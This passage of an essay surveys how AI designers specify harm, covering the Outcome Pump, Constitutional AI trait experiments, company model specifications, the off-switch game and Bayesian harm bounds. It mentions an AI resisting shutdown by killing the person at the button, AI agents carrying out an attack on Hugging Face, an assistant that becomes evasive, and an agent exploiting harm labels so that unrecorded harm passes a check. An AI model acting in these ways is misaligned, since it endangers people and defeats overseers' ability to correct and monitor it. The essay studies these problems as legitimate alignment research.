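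One critic of the essay disputed this last assumption. The pump multiplies the ordinary probability of each future by the chance that it doesn't reset that future. Suppose that without the pump, firefighters would bring your mother out in 10% of futures and an explosion would throw her out in one in a million. If you wish only for her to be outside within twenty minutes, the pump resets all the other futures and leaves these two in their original ratio, so a rescue is 100,000 times as likely as an explosion. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if its chance of not being reset is more than 100,000 times the rescue's, which might happen if you wish for the greatest possible distance.

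A short wish can be fairly safe if it asks for something that often happens anyway and doesn't ask for as much of it as possible. If you wished for your mother to get out of a fire, she would come out with burns about as often as people in her position usually do. This is little help when the goal is something nobody has ever achieved, because the machine then has no common, safe way of achieving it to use.

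### Letting a learned model fill in the wish

The assumption that a system is indifferent to anything left unspecified looks weaker now than in 2007. If you ask a language model how to get your mother out of a burning building, it will suggest ways to get her out alive without being told to.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4's ability to judge outcomes should change minds at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky developed his views on alignment. Barnett distinguishes between an AI that understands human values, a function that anyone can query to find out how good an outcome is, and an AI that cares about the answer. He accepts that MIRI never doubted that a very intelligent AI would understand human values. But such an AI might lie about them or stay silent, so a function people can query is a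 separate achievement, and one that MIRI's researchers had said would be hard. Barnett thinks GPT-4 came close to providing it, since it told good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person and did so openly. A developer could then instruct a system to ask the model instead of specifying a whole morality.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his essay saying that it had never been about what an AI could predict or understand. He wrote that the complexity of human values matters because of what a developer has to get a superintelligence to *want*. Barnett had not claimed otherwise, so the two were partly arguing about different questions.

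A commenter made a sharper objection: a program that calls a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good would also be very short, but nobody thinks it would solve alignment. A short way of referring to human values helps only if something makes the system act on those values.

GPT-4 may judge ordinary outcomes as people do, but a powerful system that searched billions of plans for the one GPT-4 rated highest would tend to find plans that GPT-4 had misjudged. "Human values" can also refer to what people would conclude after much longer reflection, rather than what they say when asked, and GPT-4 can't simply report those conclusions. Barnett thinks the standard of longer reflection is unreasonable, since Yudkowsky's essay is about judgements that already exist in your brain. Barnett seems right about everyday harms in a kitchen, because nobody needs long reflection to see that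 the guest shouldn't have the satay.

A year later, Barnett restated his main point. Around 2015, he said, many people in AI safety expected an AI to follow its stated goal rigidly to an extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. There have since been serious exceptions, including the attack on Hugging Face. But a fuller definition of harm would not obviously have stopped the agents behind that attack, because they had already recognised it as unethical.

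Barnett's argument also implies that a designer must specify more for a model that is ignorant of harm. GPT-4 can fill in what a wish leaves unsaid only because it was trained on an enormous amount of text about what people mind. The instruction "ask the model whether anyone would be hurt" can be short because the model already has the concept of harm. The same instruction would achieve nothing with the kitchen assistant that knows only successful dinners, so the designer would again have to list what to avoid.

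### Whether harm is a natural category

A trained model might hold the concept of harm in a form that nobody could use. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the example of a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict their behaviour perfectly, so it must contain their values somewhere, but nobody would know where to find them.

Neural networks trained on ordinary data often develop a single neuron or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this happens because a system that can't track every molecule needs summaries. The concept "tree" keeps the information that still matters at a distance and drops details such as the position of each cell. Wentworth calls such a concept a *natural abstraction* and expects "human" to be one too. The concept of a human would then include values, much as the concept of a tree includes branching patterns.

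Wentworth gives about a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values. Developers would then have to get a system to act on it, and the only training signal they have is flawed. If a host rates each dinner, the ratings reflect only what the host noticed. Wentworth hopes that a system which already has a concept of what people value will find it easier to use that concept than to work out how the ratings came about. The ratings would have to be good enough to point to the right concept, but too noisy to reveal the host's blind spots. Wentworth isn't sure that ratings can meet both conditions, and gives this second step a 10–20% chance if the first succeeds. Multiplying the two gives 7–14%, in line with Wentworth's overall estimate of about 10%.

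In a later comment, Wentworth gave at least 85% probability to a narrower claim, that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and was less certain that human values themselves are. Pain, injury and death are plausible natural abstractions, because predicting what animals do next requires taking them into account. Tagliabue and colleagues found a pain direction in all 25 of their models, which fits this, although similar training text could also explain it. Harm in the philosophers' sense is a less plausible candidate, because it depends on a default, and defaults such as tipping customs vary from place to place.

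*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests a further benefit of learning such concepts early. Current models have to grasp what "harmlessness" means at a very early stage, and the essay argues that this makes the concept more likely to shape their later motivations. It also acknowledges that a model can know what harmlessness means without being motivated by it.

### Five traits or one principle

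In 2023, Anthropic tested how little a designer needs to specify, using much weaker models than today's. The method, Constitutional AI, replaces human raters with a model that follows written principles. A language model writes two answers to each question, and a second model picks the one that better fits a given principle. The researchers use these choices to train a *preference model*, which scores answers, and then train an assistant to write answers that score well.

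In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) wrote four principles against each of five traits they didn't want an AI to express: a desire for power, for self-preservation, for copying itself or for an identity of its own, and a taste for risk. The resulting preference model also marked down narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, which were not on the list, and it learned to recognise some ordinary harmful answers. If the list had worked as lists do in Yudkowsky's essay, it would have discouraged only the five traits. A model that has already learned a lot about people generalises from the items on a list to something broader.

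The other version replaced the list with nine ways of asking which answer was best for humanity. One referred to the answer that "would be preferred by someone who deeply loves humanity". Another referred to the answer that showed a preference for avoiding any harm to humanity, without defining "harm".

The general principles did almost as well as the specific ones on most of the listed traits. The specific principles also did slightly better in a comparison that used the same questions and answers for both. The gap was widest for the desire for an identity, which has no obvious connection with what is good for humanity. On that trait, the preference models trained on general principles chose the better answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the model trained on a broad set of questions was better at detecting ordinary harmful answers than one trained on human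 ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness.

Crowdworkers judged the assistant trained with the general principles and human ratings of helpfulness to be nearly as harmless as one trained on principles written specifically to make it harmless. It also expressed much less interest in power and survival. Without those ratings, the assistant became evasive as training went on. When asked how to protect something essential to its survival, it recommended consulting human experts and offered to help with something simpler.

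Only the largest preference model, with 175 billion parameters, reliably discouraged the subtler traits using the general principles, although smaller models could already detect ordinary harmful answers. This is what one would expect if most of the knowledge about harm comes from the model and very little from the written principles.

The experiment also involved more specification than the principles suggest. The researchers generated 97,706 questions about problematic traits, starting from 44 they had written about the original five. The principles didn't mention power-seeking, but the questions did. The designers therefore chose which traits the system would consider, but left it to decide what counted as problematic.

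Kundu and colleagues call leaving the interpretation to the AI a "potentially huge problem", because it will depend on culture, language and the pretraining data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that any resulting bias may be difficult to detect before the system is in use. By contrast, people can read a list and object to it, but they can't foresee everything that belongs on it.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) turned the nine questions into orders for robots, including "Avoid any harm to humanity". A robot cook can apply that order to the satay only if it already knows that a swollen throat is a harm and that humanity includes this guest.

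Designers can combine broad principles with specific ones. *C3AI* (2025) used an automatic procedure to cut 58 of Anthropic's principles to the 15 it rated most useful for training. Those 15 include broad principles, such as putting humanity first, and several about sensitivity to particular cultural settings.

### What companies write down now

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 also combines the approaches. A few "hard constraints" forbid acts outright, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. For nearly everything else, the document explains what to weigh: how likely and how severe the harm would be, whether it is reversible, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. It also recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and choosing the best way to respond to all of them.

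OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, relies more on named categories and an order of priority among the people giving instructions. It tells models not to give detailed, actionable steps for activities that could hurt people or damage property, and it illustrates many of its rules with sample answers.

Neither document tries to settle philosophers' disputes about harm. Anthropic's test favours answering a question about which foods most often kill people with allergies, because most people who ask it are cooks, parents or people with allergies, and a would-be murderer could easily find the answer elsewhere. The test gives a different result for a question about which poison leaves no trace. In both cases the model has to know who tends to ask and what they could do with the answer, and the constitution doesn't contain that information.

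Anthropic explains its reasons at length because it expects a model to apply a rule better in unforeseen situations if it understands why the rule exists. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 support this only in part. In Maini and colleagues' study, moral education added less protection than sample refusals that came with reasons. Baines and colleagues' models learned more from documents that showed dispatchers applying a rule than from general accounts of obedience to it, and a few contrary examples undid most of the documents' effect.

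Reasons therefore seem to help most when they come with a worked example. None of these experiments kept the examples fixed and varied only the reasons, so nobody yet knows how much the reasons contribute.

### Asking before acting

A designer can also write down almost nothing about harm and have the system ask someone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for a particular person, although it isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

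Suppose the kitchen assistant is about to serve the satay. It estimates a 90% chance that serving the dish would be worth 10 to the host and a 10% chance that it would be worth −60. Serving nothing is worth 0. Suppose also that the host, if asked, would say no whenever the dish would be a mistake. The options then compare as follows.

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Serve the satay | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−60) = 3 |
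| Serve nothing | 0 |
| Ask the host | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 |

Asking beats the next best option by 6. Writing *U* for the value of the action to the host, the general formula for this advantage is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)}

which here is the smaller of 9 and 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that its plan might be good for her and might be bad.

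The Outcome Pump also had a button, but it acted to prevent a press, so it dropped a beam on the only person who could press it. The robot in the off-switch game treats a press as evidence that its plan was bad. Its goal is to do what is best for the person at the switch, and it serves that goal better by letting her stop it.

The assistant in this example needs only to suspect that the host might value the result much less than the assistant expects. It doesn't need to know why the dish might be worth −60, or have any idea of allergies or suffering. This suspicion is much less than a concept of harm, but the ignorant assistant may lack even that. After thousands of successful dinners, it may be certain that satay is worth 10. Asking and serving then have the same value, so it serves the dish if asking has even the slightest disadvantage.

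If questions annoy the host, the assistant also needs some idea of *which* plans might be bad. Suppose each question is worth −1 to the host, and let *p* be the probability that a dish would be worth −60. As long as serving the dish looks better than serving nothing, asking gains 60*p* − 1, so it is worthwhile only when *p* is above about 1.7%. An assistant that puts *p* at 10% for satay and 0.1% for roast chicken asks about the satay and serves the chicken without asking. An assistant that knows only that one dinner in a thousand goes badly wrong puts *p* at 0.1% for both and never asks. If it put *p* high enough for both, it would ask about both, much as the pessimistic agent keeps turning to its mentor. To ask at the right times, the assistant needs a signal that varies with danger, though this could be a crude stand-in for harm.

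The value of deferring also depends on how reliable the host is. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever answer is right, asking is worth 9 − 15*e*. Once she is wrong more than 40% of the time, serving the satay without asking is worth more. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

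The robot also has less reason to ask as it becomes surer of what the person wants. If it is completely certain, it has no reason to let someone who might make a mistake overrule it. This is sensible when the robot is right, but it means the guarantee is lost when the robot is confident and wrong.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states the underlying assumption that the robot doesn't know the utility of its action but the human does. In the kitchen example, the host has to know that satay contains peanuts and care what happens to the guest. A host who wanted to murder her would let the assistant go ahead, and by the rules of the game the assistant would have done its job perfectly. This approach relies on the overseer to have the concept of harm, so the guest's safety depends on the host's knowledge and goodwill.

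### Putting a bound on the risk

An overseer can't answer every question in person, so some researchers want an automatic check that blocks any action with too high a probability of harm. Nobody knows the true probability, so in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper bound on it.

The problem is like consulting a committee whose members have different theories about the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote could override that member's warning. Always deferring to the most frightened member would be safe, but then even the least plausible theory could block almost any action. One solution is to take account of how plausible each theory is.

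The system starts with a list of theories and updates the probability of each as data comes in. To assess an action, it multiplies each theory's current probability by the chance of harm that theory predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product as the bound. In the following example, the action is serving satay to the guest with the allergy.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
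|---|---|---|---|
| Satay is safe for everyone | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Half of people with the allergy react | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Nearly all of them react | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The second theory has the highest product, so the bound is 50%. Averaging over the theories would give about 5.5%, so a check that blocked anything above 10% would have let the dish through.

The guarantee works because, with enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one. After that, another theory can have a higher product only by predicting more harm than the true theory does, so the bound can't be too low. Before then, it can be too low. If the third theory in the table is correct, for example, the real risk is 90%, well above the bound. Bengio and colleagues prove that the guarantee eventually begins to hold, but a user can't determine from the theorem when it does.

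It also requires the true theory to be on the list with a probability above zero, and the observations to be independent samples from the same source. An assistant that learns from its own cooking breaks the second condition, because what it serves today affects what it sees tomorrow. Bengio and colleagues treat such data separately. Their bounds generally hold only with some probability, and they usually become looser as the user asks for more certainty.

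The proof also assumes that no two theories make identical predictions about the data. The company's recordings break this assumption if none of them includes a guest with an allergy, because the three theories in the table then predict the same recordings. Recording more such dinners would not show which theory is right. The bound would still depend on how plausible each theory seemed at the start.

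To represent harm, the method needs only an event, *H*, that either happens or doesn't. Bengio and colleagues note that this allows many definitions of harm, including those of Richens and of Beckers. The developer doesn't have to write down a safety rule, but somebody has to build a process that produces information about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. The data might record directly whether harm occurred, or a fixed rule or a language model might judge this from the resulting state of the world. They warn that a language model might do so unreliably.

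When harm is reduced to a yes or no, the check depends heavily on where that line falls. If *H* includes a slightly burnt tongue, the check will block most soups, but if it includes only deaths, a dish that puts every guest in hospital will pass. If *H* is to follow the counterfactual definition of harm, whatever sets *H* needs a causal model and a default action.

The label can also be wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that looks for unusual states in which harm occurs but the system records that it didn't. If the kitchen counts a dinner as harmful only when a guest falls ill at the table, slow poisons pass the check. The assistant can then serve them without malice, because nothing blocks those dishes. A doctor who telephoned every guest a week later would catch more of these cases, but only because the doctor knows what to ask about. As with filters for training data, whoever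 decides what to record must already have the concept of harm.
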